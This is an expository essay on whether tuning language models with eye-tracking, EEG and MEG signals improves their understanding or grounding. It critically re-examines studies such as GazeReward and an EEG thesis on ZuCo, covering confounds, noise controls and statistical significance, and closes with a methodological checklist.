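- *Information.* The writers of the training text had contact with the world, so the text carries information about it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and they can still talk about it because they learned of it from others.
- *Function.* When developers fine-tune a model on people's judgements of which answers are factually accurate, they select internal states because those states help to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

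More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can be enough in some restricted domains. The model Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal record of the board. When they changed a piece in that record, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered position.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning can hardly determine whether a system means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system doesn't have to be impressive for its states to be meaningful, since some very simple organisms have meaningful internal states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, considers grounding something that only organisms achieve, through encounters with a world that matters to them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023)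 objects that it's unclear what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounding is evidence of understanding, and they point out that edge-detecting neurons represent edges without understanding anything about them.

### Could a reader supply the link to the world?

None of these philosophers discusses brain-tuning, but their theories suggest a better argument for it than Agrawal's appeal to expertise. A person who reads "dog" has met dogs, and those encounters affect how their brain responds to the word. A model trained on that response might indirectly acquire some of the contact with the world that it lacks.

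Recordings are also not form in Bender and Koller's terms. Someone who understands an expression e has arrived at an intent i, and their brain's response r depends partly on i. A dataset of sentences and recordings therefore consists of pairs (e, r), in which r is a trace of the intent that the text leaves out. But r also depends on the look of the words, the reader's alertness and other things, and two very different intents may produce nearly the same r. Even a perfect recording would not settle whether the model understands, since the model receives r as one more list of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about models that link words to images, arguing that connecting vectors to other vectors leaves open how any of them connect to the world.

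Under a causal theory, the value of a recording depends on what information it adds. Someone who reads "dog" in a scanner is responding to a word on a screen, so the recording is linked to real dogs through the reader's memory. Text is linked to them in the same way, through the writer's memory. Many of the things described in the Harry Potter data don't exist, and the people who listened to Moth stories had not witnessed the events, so whatever these recordings carry about particular events came from the words, which the model already has. The recordings could add something about how experience has shaped a reader's general concepts, such as what kicking feels like, but text already supplies this kind of link in far greater quantity.

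Teleological theories are less favourable to brain-tuning because they make it important what counts as success. Suppose a reader who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia reads a sentence saying so. The reader notices no error, and their brain responds as it does to any ordinary statement. Brain-tuning rewards the model for predicting that response, whereas a judge who rates answers for accuracy would mark the sentence wrong. Brain-tuning thus selects internal states for tracking readers' reactions, whether or not the readers are right. Preference labels that reward accuracy link the model to the world much better, and they cost less.

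Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They doubt that its states are about anything beyond the matching task, because training rewarded only matching.

Othello-GPT suggests one way that brain recordings could still help a model understand language, though the effect would be weak. The best way to predict a reader's response might be to keep track of what the text describes, just as the best way to predict Othello moves was to keep track of the board. Brain-tuning would then favor internal states that represent the described situation. But Othello has strict rules and a small, fixed set of pieces, and its game transcripts have none of the noise found in fMRI recordings. A few thousand noisy images would add little to what the model had already learned about situations from text.

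### Ability, mechanism and meaning

People who ask whether a model understands language may be asking about ability, mechanism or meaning. Ability is what the model can do, such as answer questions about a story it has not seen before. Mechanism is how it does this, for example by tracking who is where or by relying on telltale words. Meaning concerns whether its words and internal states are about anything, apart from what people read into them.

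A model's good test results don't show how it produced them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs. In another study, small changes to the stories made its performance much worse, even though they still required the same inference. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring too much from information that researchers can extract from a model. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

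Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers by the same computations. On their theory, though, only the trained model's states refer to the world, because the other model has no history that could give its states a function. If they are right, no test of the two models could reveal this difference.

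Experiments that train models on human signals can directly test whether the training improves language ability, provided they include a shuffled control. They can also provide evidence about mechanism if researchers look inside the tuned model and change its parts, as they did with Othello-GPT. A high brain score alone is weaker evidence of understanding, since it shows that a regression can extract brain-related information from the model.

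Experiments can answer the question about meaning only if one first adopts a theory of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would ask whether tuning changed the relations between concepts. A teleological theorist would ask whether the tuned states followed the facts or the reader's beliefs when the two disagreed, which researchers could test with false statements that some readers believe. Searle would not count either result as evidence of understanding, because the man in the Chinese room could work through a brain-tuned program by hand like any other.

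## Do eye movements teach a model anything?

Researchers have tested eye movements for longer than any other human signal used to train language models. They have reported gains from gaze data on more than a dozen language tasks, but they disagree about why. Gaze data may help because it reflects comprehension, or only because it contains information about words that a model can get from text.

### What slows a reader down

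Readers look longer at words that are long, rare or unexpected. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reviews evidence that an agreement error usually lengthens the first fixation and makes readers look back at once, while an odd meaning affects later measures, such as total reading time. Hollenstein and colleagues cite a finding that about 40 per cent of backward jumps land on words with a grammatical link to other words. A model trained on these patterns might learn which words matter and where a sentence breaks down.

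However, text already supplies much of what determines reading time, including each word's length, frequency and unexpectedness. Psycholinguists measure unexpectedness as surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of a word given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Language models already compute p for every word.

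In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 to predict gaze duration, using eye-movement recordings from 107 native English speakers. On new texts, it explained 35.5 per cent of the variation in reading time, only about four percentage points more than a simple formula based on word length and frequency, which explained 31.4 per cent. The unexplained variation, nearly two-thirds of the total, includes noise, differences between readers and any traces of comprehension that the predictor missed.

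They then used the predictor to steer a Llama model as it wrote short stories. At each step, the program multiplied each candidate text's predicted reading time by a chosen weight and added the result to that candidate's log probability. A weight of 2 favoured words that take longer to read, and a weight of −2 favoured quicker ones. In a story about a woman who never wins, she finished "in second place" with a weight of −2 and was "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up" with a weight of 2.

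Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers read the stories while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze, and reading times changed in the intended direction in both groups. For the native speakers, word length and prevalence (the share of people who know a word) explained the whole change. The harder texts slowed the non-native speakers somewhat more than those two factors predicted, possibly because those texts contained many words they didn't know. The language model mostly learned from the predictor to prefer shorter or longer words, and more common or rarer ones.

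Gaze duration is an early measure. In preliminary tests, the team found that a late measure, the kind associated with reinterpreting a sentence, was much harder to predict from text. A predictor therefore does worst on the parts of gaze most likely to reflect comprehension.

The most capable language models are not the best at predicting reading times. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) tune language models directly to predict reading times. They note that larger models fit the data better only up to a point, after which they fit worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also suggests that less capable models fit better, since an n-gram model predicts each word from only the few words before it. Tuning a strong model to match human reading times could therefore make its predictions more like those of a weaker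 one.

### From word classes to reading paths

The early experiments used much weaker language programs than today's. Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2016) wanted to tag parts of speech in languages with little hand-labelled text. In *Weakly supervised part-of-speech tagging using eye-tracking data*, they trained a tagger on raw text, a dictionary and the eye movements of ordinary readers. A dictionary might list "back" as a noun, a verb or an adverb, and gaze gave the tagger extra clues for choosing between them. The tagger used 22 features, including word length and frequency as well as gaze.

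The most telling result, according to Hollenstein and colleagues, is that Barrett and colleagues' method worked better when every occurrence of a word got the average gaze data for that word than when each occurrence got its own. Klerke and Plank (2019), in *At a glance*, also found that pooled gaze data helped a tagger more than data that kept readers separate, and they found almost no gain when the task was to mark the phrases in a sentence.

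Averaging a word's eye-movement data across its occurrences gives a less noisy value than a single reading, which may explain the average's advantage. But "back" then gets the same value in "my back hurts" and "back the car up", so the average can't show how readers understood either sentence. The tagger therefore benefited from a property of the word itself, much like its frequency.

*Sequence Classification with Human Attention* (Barrett, Bingel and colleagues, 2018) used gaze to guide attention in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The paper reported substantial gains in classifying sentiment, finding grammatical errors and detecting abusive language, without needing gaze data for the texts in those tasks.

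In 2020 Ekta Sood and colleagues built gaze predictions into the attention mechanism of neural networks that paraphrase or shorten sentences. They trained the gaze predictor partly on eye movements simulated by E-Z Reader, a psychological model that uses factors such as a word's frequency and predictability.

Researchers then moved to BERT and related models, which they tested on GLUE, the set of language tests mentioned earlier. Gaze-infused BERT changes the model's attention using reading measures that another program predicts from the text. Other systems use the reading path, the order in which the eyes visited the words. If a reader of "the keys to the cabinet are missing" looked at "keys", "cabinet", "are", "keys" again and then "missing", the program arranges BERT's representations of the words in that order before combining them. Shuwen Deng and colleagues applied this method to GLUE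 in 2023 with synthetic paths.

In *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision* (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2024), two modules run side by side during fine-tuning, one with reading paths and one without. An extra error term lets the gaze module influence the language model, which works without gaze data after fine-tuning.

These studies report better scores than the same models reach on text alone. Bondar and colleagues note in their review that real and synthetic gaze have given comparable results. This helps researchers who lack an eye-tracker, but it casts doubt on the claim that the gains come from readers' comprehension, because a program generates synthetic gaze without anyone understanding the text.

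The tasks are now mostly of historical interest. Models trained on text handle sentiment, word classes and most grammatical errors well, so a gain for a 2016 tagger or a recurrent network is weak evidence of what gaze could add to a current model. Since 2024, some of the work has moved to tuning large models towards the answers people prefer.

### Gaze as a reward

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (2024), Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues used gaze to help a model write text with a chosen sentiment. They used synthetic reading paths to build pairs of better and worse outputs, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. They concluded that gaze can be a valuable signal for tuning, although they tested only one narrow task.

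Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, took a more general approach called GazeReward, which adds gaze to the reward model itself. It works as follows:

1. A frozen predictor reads a prompt and an answer and estimates one to five reading measures for each word or piece of a word, such as total reading time.
2. A small network with about half a million parameters converts these numbers into lists as long as the reward model's own word representations.
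3. The system either adds these lists to the word representations or places them before the text as a separate sequence.
4. The reward model, a version of Llama 3 or Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, outputs a single number r as its score for the answer.
5. Training compares the scores of two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred.

The probability that the model assigns to the answer people preferred is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ is the score of that answer and r₂ is the score of the other. If the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the error, which is the negative natural log of this probability, is 0.47. If training widens the gap between the scores to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the error falls to 0.13. The procedure doesn't define a good reading pattern in advance, so the model has to learn from the preference labels which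 patterns go with better answers.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each reward model with the same model trained without gaze data, and all 30 combinations of model, dataset and method in their main results improved with gaze. Llama 3 8B rose from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent correct on one set of 416 answer pairs, and from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent on another set of 364. The second gain is 9.1 points, or about 33 more pairs correct, but the paper reports it as 17 per cent because it divides the gain by the starting score.

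The baselines were weak, given that random guessing would score 50 per cent. On RewardBench, a broader test, the Mistral model scored 41.2 per cent without gaze data, which is worse than chance, and 60.5 per cent with it. The gains are consistent enough to be real, but they may be smaller for a reward model that is already good. The team left training a chatbot with the reward model to future work.

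### What predicted gaze can add

All the gaze in GazeReward was synthetic, and the predictor saw exactly the same text as the reward model. Call the text T, the human preference Y and the predicted gaze G. Since G is a fixed function of T, anyone who has the text could in principle work out the gaze. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; G | T) = 0,

which means that once the text is known, predicted gaze carries no further information about the preference. Real gaze could, because a person's eyes may respond to a mistake or a joke that the model has missed.

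A gain is still possible. A chess program's evaluation is also a function of the position on the board, yet it can help a weak player who couldn't have worked it out. Synthetic gaze could help in the same way if the predictor learned something from its readers that the language model can't easily compute. The human contribution is in the predictor's parameters, which were fitted to recordings of 73 people for one predictor and 114 for the other. Neither group had read any of the answers that the reward model scored.

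The chess comparison holds only if the smaller predictor is better than the reward model at something. The predictor gave the best Llama results on the second dataset, but with 17.5 million parameters against the reward model's 8 billion, it is unlikely to have understood the answers better. It more likely supplied a simple summary that the reward model would otherwise have had to learn from about 6,000 training pairs. For instance, the total predicted reading time for an answer is close to a measure of its length, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that longer answers often receive higher scores.

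The extra inputs and the added network might also have improved training regardless of the gaze values. A gain from synthetic gaze therefore shows only that some function of the text was a helpful input. To attribute the gain to human reading data, researchers would have to show that it shrinks when they replace the gaze predictor with one trained on scrambled reading times, or with a formula based on word length and frequency.

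Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recognised part of the problem when they recommended recording people's gaze as they read chatbot answers. Some of them did this in a laboratory for *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025).

### Gaze from real readers

Bondar and colleagues ran the more careful test of real gaze. They used 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recordings from 38 people who each read one sentence from every pair. They tuned Mistral 7B to prefer the grammatical sentence, using DPO with an extra error term:

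cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's representations of the two sentences, and the cosine is close to 1 when they are similar. The second factor is the distance between two lists of reading measures, one from a reader of each sentence. If the cosine is 0.9, the term is 2.7 when the distance is 3 and 0.45 when it is 0.5. Training thus pushes the two representations apart more strongly if people read the sentences differently.

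The test was to judge whether new sentences were grammatical, without any gaze data. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Sentences like the training data | Different kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| Tuned on text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| Extra term without the gaze distance | 0.471 | 0.452 |
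| Extra term with gaze from individual readers | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| Extra term with gaze averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |

Tuning on text alone made the model slightly worse, probably because it overfitted the small dataset. Adding gaze from individual readers produced the best scores, and the extra term was not enough without the gaze distance. This is better evidence that gaze helps than most earlier work provides.

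The version in the last row, which averaged gaze over readers, did worse than the best version, even though averaging should remove personal quirks and leave a clearer trace of how the error affected people. On different kinds of sentence, it did about as well as the version with no gaze. In the best version, each sentence pair appeared 20 times in training with different randomly chosen readers. Because each comparison used two different people, the distance partly measured how differently they read in general, and the slowest ZuCo reader took nearly three times as long per sentence as the quickest. Some of the gain may therefore come from randomly varying the strength of the push, which can help a model avoid overfitting when it has only 153 examples.

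Bondar and colleagues also added synthetic reading paths for 30 more sentence pairs, but this made almost no difference. It changed the score from 0.472 to 0.471 on familiar kinds of sentence and from 0.436 to 0.446 on others.

Chang and colleagues recorded gaze in more ordinary conditions. They had 59 online workers ask chatbots about topics of their choice, read the answers and mark which they preferred, while a website tracked their mouse movements and, through their own webcams, their eyes. The team trained programs to predict the preferences from this behaviour, then used the predictions to tune eight small language models with DPO. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the tuned models' answers from 1 to 10.

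| Used to predict preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in answer score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Behaviour with gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Behaviour with mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |

Gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the tuned models did better without it. The researchers suspect that the program had fitted noise in the gaze data. The accuracy figures for behaviour are probably too high, because they chose the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61 per cent. Webcams track the eyes much less precisely than laboratory equipment, so this is a fair test of webcam gaze data but not of gaze in general.

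In this study, people spent longer on answers they liked and read further into them, so reading time indicated interest more than comprehension. In the grammar study, a long look was a sign of difficulty. Page layout also affected where people looked. When two answers were side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one and the upper middle of the left-hand one.

### Separating comprehension from word statistics

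The simplest control is to replace gaze with word length, frequency and surprisal, and check whether real gaze adds anything to them. This extends the frequency baseline that Hollenstein and colleagues recommended. Säuberli and colleagues made this comparison with length and frequency, but for predicting reading times, not for improving a model's language ability. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, Bondar and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues compared their gaze-trained models with text-only versions, but none tested whether simple word statistics would have worked as well.

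None of these three teams ran a shuffled control either. For the grammar study, this control would assign each gaze distance to the wrong sentence pair, which keeps the variation between readers but removes any connection with the error. A stricter version for word-level gaze would swap reading times only between words of similar length, frequency and surprisal, which keeps the statistics the same and removes only the reader's response to the particular passage.

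A more direct test would train one model on gaze from people who answered questions about a passage correctly and another on gaze from people who answered them incorrectly. If comprehension is what helps, the first model should improve more. The ZuCo readers answered such questions, but they got most of them right, which leaves few misunderstood sentences to train on.

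## Does EEG teach a model anything? A worked example

The eye-movement studies did not settle whether gaze helps because it reflects comprehension or because it repeats word statistics. EEG might reflect comprehension better, since it records the brain's response. In a thesis on EEG, Agrawal hoped that people could supply knowledge BERT lacks. The thesis is a good example because its experiment is small enough to check with simple arithmetic and its problems are common in this line of research.

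### Eight ways of adding the signals

The task was to sort Wikipedia sentences by the relation they express: award, education, founder, job title, nationality, political affiliation, visited or wife. Agrawal took 302 sentences from ZuCo, trained on 236 and tested on the other 66. The EEG and gaze data came only from the reader with the highest evaluation scores.

One variant added EEG to BERT's representation of each word, another added gaze, and a third added both. A fourth made BERT ignore the words the reader had skipped. The other four worked on whole sentences. BERT produces one list of 768 numbers to represent a sentence, and Agrawal reduced the sentence's EEG to 105 numbers, one per electrode. One variant joined the two lists end to end, one joined them after a small neural network had processed the EEG, one multiplied them, and one added the network's output to BERT's list.

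The table shows averages over the runs. F1 combines precision (of the sentences given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the sentences that should have a label, the share that were given it).

| Version | Runs | F1 | Accuracy | Correct out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 10 | 0.635 | 64.9% | 42.8 |
| Word-level EEG | 10 | 0.645 | 66.0% | 43.5 |
| Word-level gaze | 10 | 0.634 | 64.9% | 42.8 |
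| Word-level EEG and gaze | 10 | 0.642 | 65.5% | 43.2 |
| Skipped words ignored | 5 | 0.592 | 60.6% | 40.0 |
| Sentence EEG, joined | 5 | 0.126 | 24.8% | 16.3 |
| Sentence EEG, joined after a network | 5 | 0.123 | 24.6% | 16.2 |
| Sentence EEG, multiplied | 1 | 0.115 | 23.1% | 15.3 |
| Sentence EEG, added after a network | 10 | 0.661 | 67.3% | 44.4 |

Five of the eight variants had a lower F1 than plain BERT. Three of those collapsed, probably because of a fault in training, such as EEG values on a very different scale. I suspect a fault because a classifier can normally learn to ignore extra numbers supplied alongside BERT's output. Agrawal concluded from the last row that EEG helps.

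### A gain of fewer than two sentences

The best variant was 2.4 points more accurate than plain BERT, which on 66 sentences is 1.6 more correct answers. For a model whose true accuracy is 65 per cent, the standard error of its score on 66 sentences is about 5.9 points. Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise, since only the sentences that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If there were ten such sentences and the EEG version got six of them right, its net gain would be two sentences, more than Agrawal found. Two equally accurate models would produce a result at least that favourable to the EEG version 38 per cent of the time.

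Some of these sentences also have more than one defensible label. Agrawal cites a sentence in which Clinton receives a degree and wins a Rhodes scholarship. The label could be education or award, but only one counts as correct. A couple of such sentences could account for the whole gain.

Repeating the experiment ten times does not help with this, because Agrawal describes only one division into training and test sentences, and the ten runs differ in the randomness of training. F1 had a standard deviation of 0.021 across runs for plain BERT and 0.023 for the best variant, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.021² + 0.023²)/10) ≈ 0.010. The gain of 0.026 is 2.6 times that, and luck in training would produce a gap this large about once in 50 comparisons. But Agrawal made eight comparisons and had no separate set of sentences for choosing among the variants, so the best variant is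 the one that scored highest on the test sentences. Multiplying the probability by eight, the standard Bonferroni correction, gives about 0.14.

The thesis also lacks a control that replaces the EEG data with random numbers. The network in the best variant has about 1.26 million adjustable parameters, and adding it could change how BERT trains regardless of which numbers the network receives. A fair comparison would feed 105 random values per sentence through the same network.

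Agrawal also reports that the gain disappeared when the trained models ran without the EEG signals. BERT had therefore learned nothing from the EEG that it could use without it. The EEG gave the model extra information about each test sentence, recorded from someone who had already read it.

Agrawal argued that scores are not everything, and that the signals made BERT more "confident" by increasing the weight it gave to keywords. However, plain BERT already ranked "founded" first in a sentence about the founding of a magazine. The word-level EEG model gave high attention to "the", which Agrawal attributes to that word having the largest total EEG value in the training sentences. The gaze model favoured "married", which the reader had looked at in 29 of its 32 occurrences, over "the", which they had looked at in 157 of 299. Both patterns are statistics about words and do not depend on how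 the reader understood a particular sentence.

### Why an untrained BERT improved so much

In one experiment in the thesis, EEG raised the score by far more than chance could explain. As a robustness check, Agrawal replaced BERT's parameters with random ones and trained the model on the 236 sentences alone. Without signals, the model scored 27 per cent. Word-level EEG raised the score to 44 per cent, and sentence-level EEG added through the network raised it to 53 per cent, or about 17 more sentences. Gaze made almost no difference, with a score of 28 per cent.

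Agrawal reasoned that if the signals were useless, every version should do equally badly. This does show that the EEG contained something that distinguished award sentences from education sentences, but the difference could have come from when the person read them.

In the original ZuCo paper, Hollenstein and colleagues report that they grouped the sentences in this reading task into blocks, one for each relation. Each block began with a definition of the relation and a practice round, and every reader saw the sentences in the same order. With about 40 sentences per relation and an average of 4.2 seconds per sentence, a block took roughly three minutes to read.

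Blocks like these are a known problem in EEG classification. The signal changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the material, as the electrodes' contact with the skin changes and the person tires or shifts position. Recordings made a minute apart therefore resemble each other more than recordings made twenty minutes apart. If each category has its own block, a classifier can get the category right by learning when a recording was made, without using anything about the content. The problem is best known from attempts to identify what kind of picture a person is looking at, where accuracy can collapse when the pictures appear in random order.

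Suppose the power at one electrode drifts steadily from 10 to 18 units over eight blocks. Award sentences then have values between 10 and 11, education sentences between 11 and 12, and so on. A test sentence with a value of 11.4 must be about education, whatever its words. Agrawal's division of the data would make this inference easy, because each test sentence came from the same three minutes as about 30 training sentences.

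The blocks create a second problem. The reader knew which relation to look for before each sentence appeared, so the EEG may also contain traces of the instruction. Brain activity may differ when the reader is looking for awards rather than universities, but a model that detects this difference is detecting the label the experimenters gave the reader.

Some evidence fits the timing explanation. Agrawal rescaled the gaze values within each sentence, which removes any slow drift, and the gaze values did not help. Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they used ZuCo's normal-reading sentences, which the ZuCo papers do not describe as grouped by relation. When their model started with random word representations, the nearest equivalent to an untrained BERT, its F1 on relation detection was 0.452 from text alone and at most 0.414 with EEG. Their experiment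 also differed in averaging the EEG over readers and allowing several relations per sentence, but it did not show the large benefit from EEG.

There is also some evidence against it. Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett (2020), in *Human brain activity for machine attention*, checked ZuCo for differences between recording days. Participants had read half of the film reviews on each day. A classifier given selected EEG features could not distinguish the two halves (45 to 50 per cent accuracy on test data), although it distinguished normal reading from searching for a relation with 86 to 100 per cent accuracy. But the test does not cover drift between blocks within a session, and the result may not apply to Agrawal's work, which used all 105 electrodes.

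Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues (2019), who made ZuCo, were more cautious about their own data. In the first round, participants did normal reading and relation search on different days, and *ZuCo 2.0* warns that differences between the two might come mostly from the change of session. The team therefore recorded the second round in one session, alternating blocks of normal reading and relation search. Each relation-search block still contained only one relation, so anyone who classifies relations from those recordings has the same problem.

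Agrawal did not run the controls that could distinguish between these explanations. The simplest control would replace the EEG with each sentence's position in the session. If position worked as well, the 53 per cent could be explained without assuming that the EEG reflects understanding.

### A dictionary of brain responses

Agrawal also tested whether EEG could help with sentences that nobody had read in the laboratory, using a dictionary of average EEG values for 2,253 words. The EEG for a new sentence was the average of the entries for its words. Agrawal trained on 1,126 further sentences from the Wikipedia collection and tested on 275.

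F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.680, and accuracy from 72.1 to 72.6 per cent, or 1.3 more correct sentences. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was 0.011 for both models, about twice the gain. Agrawal counted this as further support, but a difference this small would be expected even if the dictionary had no effect.

An earlier experiment had already cast doubt on the benefit of EEG. In *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals*, Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues (2019) built similar dictionaries from the averages of all 12 readers and applied them to four tasks on larger collections of text. EEG raised the score for recognising names from 94.0 to 94.6 but lowered the other three, including from 76.9 to 76.4 on the same Wikipedia collection and from 57.1 to 54.3 on three-way sentiment. Gaze raised three of the four scores. Between 26 and 41 per cent of the words in the new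 texts had no entry in the dictionary, which limited the effect either signal could have.

### Better baselines

Other studies of EEG on ZuCo have used more readers and stronger comparisons. The table gives F1 in per cent. The EEG column shows the best of several EEG versions, while each control had only one version, so the comparison favours EEG.

| Study and task | Text only | Control | Gaze | Best EEG |
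|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues, relations | 57.7 | none | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues, sentiment, recurrent | 89.3 | 91.3 (noise) | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Same, sentiment, convolutional | 89.3 | 88.3 (noise) | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Same, relations, recurrent | 62.3 | 62.5 (noise) | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| Same, relations, convolutional | 62.3 | 51.1 (noise) | 59.3 | 70.7 |
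| Muttenthaler and colleagues, relations between nouns | 70.6 | 66.5 (word frequency) | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Same, job titles in Wikipedia | 54.7 | 60.6 (word frequency) | 58.8 | 60.7 |
| Same, sentences with names | 74.7 | 77.6 (word frequency) | 77.3 | 77.6 |

Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues found gains from recorded EEG on all four of their main tasks, and most were statistically significant. But they compared the models only with versions trained on text, so the gains could come from additional inputs of any kind.

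Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues dealt with this in 2021. They gave BERT's output and the EEG separate networks and joined the results before the final classification. As a control, they replaced the EEG with random vectors of the same size, because noise added during training can make a model generalise better. The table includes two EEG networks, a recurrent one and a convolutional one that scans for patterns over stretches of several lengths.

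When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, noise raised the recurrent version's score from 89.3 to 91.3, close to the best EEG version's 91.5. Without the noise baseline, researchers would have attributed the whole gain to EEG. In the convolutional version, EEG raised the score and noise lowered it. On the relation task, EEG beat noise by 7 points in one design and by almost 20 in the other.

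The relation result is the best evidence in these studies that EEG adds something, and the normal-reading sentences make a block effect less likely. However, the researchers tested statistical significance only against the text baseline, not against noise. Noise was also a weak control. A word's average EEG varies with its length, its frequency and how many readers skipped it, while a random vector is unrelated to the word, so EEG could outperform noise just by carrying that information. The model also needed EEG for every test sentence, as Agrawal's did.

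Muttenthaler and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn from EEG, because their finished model runs on text alone. They reduced each word's EEG to one number, its strongest response among selected electrodes, and trained the attention of a recurrent network to match those numbers, as Barrett and colleagues had done with gaze in 2018. They had no noise baseline, but they did train the same attention on word frequencies from a large collection of British English.

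They concluded that EEG was more informative than strong baselines. On each of two tasks, only one of the 14 EEG versions beat word frequency, and by 0.1 points or less. On the third task, relations between nouns, word frequency lowered the score. The best EEG version scored 0.8 points higher than no guidance, but half of the 14 versions scored lower than no guidance.

Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2019 when they used EEG only as an extra prediction target during training. Accuracy at recognising names was 87.3 per cent with no extra target, 87.3 with EEG, 91.3 with word frequency and 91.8 with both. The network also predicted EEG more accurately when it learned to predict word frequency as well, which suggests that part of what it could learn from the EEG was word frequency.

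### Decoding text from noise

Other researchers work in the opposite direction, trying to reconstruct text from brain recordings, usually to help people who cannot speak. Their control experiments also matter here, because a recording that contains no recoverable information about a sentence is unlikely to improve how a model handles that sentence.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues examined a widely used design that feeds ZuCo's EEG into a pretrained text generator. They trained it on either real EEG or random numbers and tested each version on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, roughly the share of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence. The model scored 39.3 per cent when trained and tested on EEG, and 39.7 per cent when trained and tested on random numbers.

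Earlier studies had missed this partly because of teacher forcing. During testing, the program was given the correct previous word at each step, even if it had generated a different one, so it only had to guess the next word from a correct beginning. Without this help, BLEU-1 fell to 13.7 for EEG and 14.2 for random numbers. Given the EEG for a lukewarm film review, the program wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". One of the other text generators did slightly better with EEG than with noise (16.6 against 15.5), but Jo and colleagues gave no measure of spread to judge the difference by. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) noted that several representative systems still relied on teacher forcing in their tests.

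Noise has also performed as well as real recordings in MEG. In 2025, d'Ascoli and colleagues published a method that takes three seconds of MEG from the start of each word a person hears, then decodes all the words of a sentence together. Two words that begin 0.3 seconds apart share 2.7 seconds of recording. By lining up the shared part, the network can work out the gap between them even from noise, and so roughly how long the first word lasted. This narrows the choice of words, since "the" is usually much shorter than "remember".

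*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) measured the effect on the 50 most frequent words in recordings of one person listening to about 80 hours of speech. Guessing would score 2 per cent.

| Input to the decoder | Correct words |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, words decoded together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal, words decoded together | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
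| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal, each word decoded separately | 5.8% |

They found the same effect in 32 other people. Like the blocks in ZuCo, the overlapping windows gave the program information about time that could be mistaken for information about language.

In their next experiment, decoding was more accurate with the real recordings than in any of the controls. They decoded each word separately, combined five recordings of the same word, and used a language model to choose among plausible sentences. On 100 short sentences of the kind a patient might need, the system got 36.6 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 73.8 per cent for the language model alone. The error rate was 97.1 per cent with noise in place of the MEG, and 88.3 per cent with brain responses assigned to the wrong words.

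MEG recordings therefore contain information about which word a person heard, at least when the vocabulary is 92 words and the starting times are known. But a language model already gets the words as input. A recording can improve the model only if it contains something about the sentence beyond its words, and a decoding experiment does not test for that.

### A checklist for studies of this kind

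1. Convert the gain into test sentences. If two models differ in correctness on 15 per cent of the sentences, it takes roughly a thousand test sentences to establish a gain of 2.4 points.
2. Find out what the reported spread measures. Repeated runs on one division of the data cover luck in training, while repeated divisions also cover the choice of sentences.
3. Count the variants, and look for a separate set of sentences on which the researchers chose the best one.
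4. Look up the order in which readers saw the material. If sentences with the same label came together, the study needs a control that uses only their position in the session, or test data from a different session with a different order.
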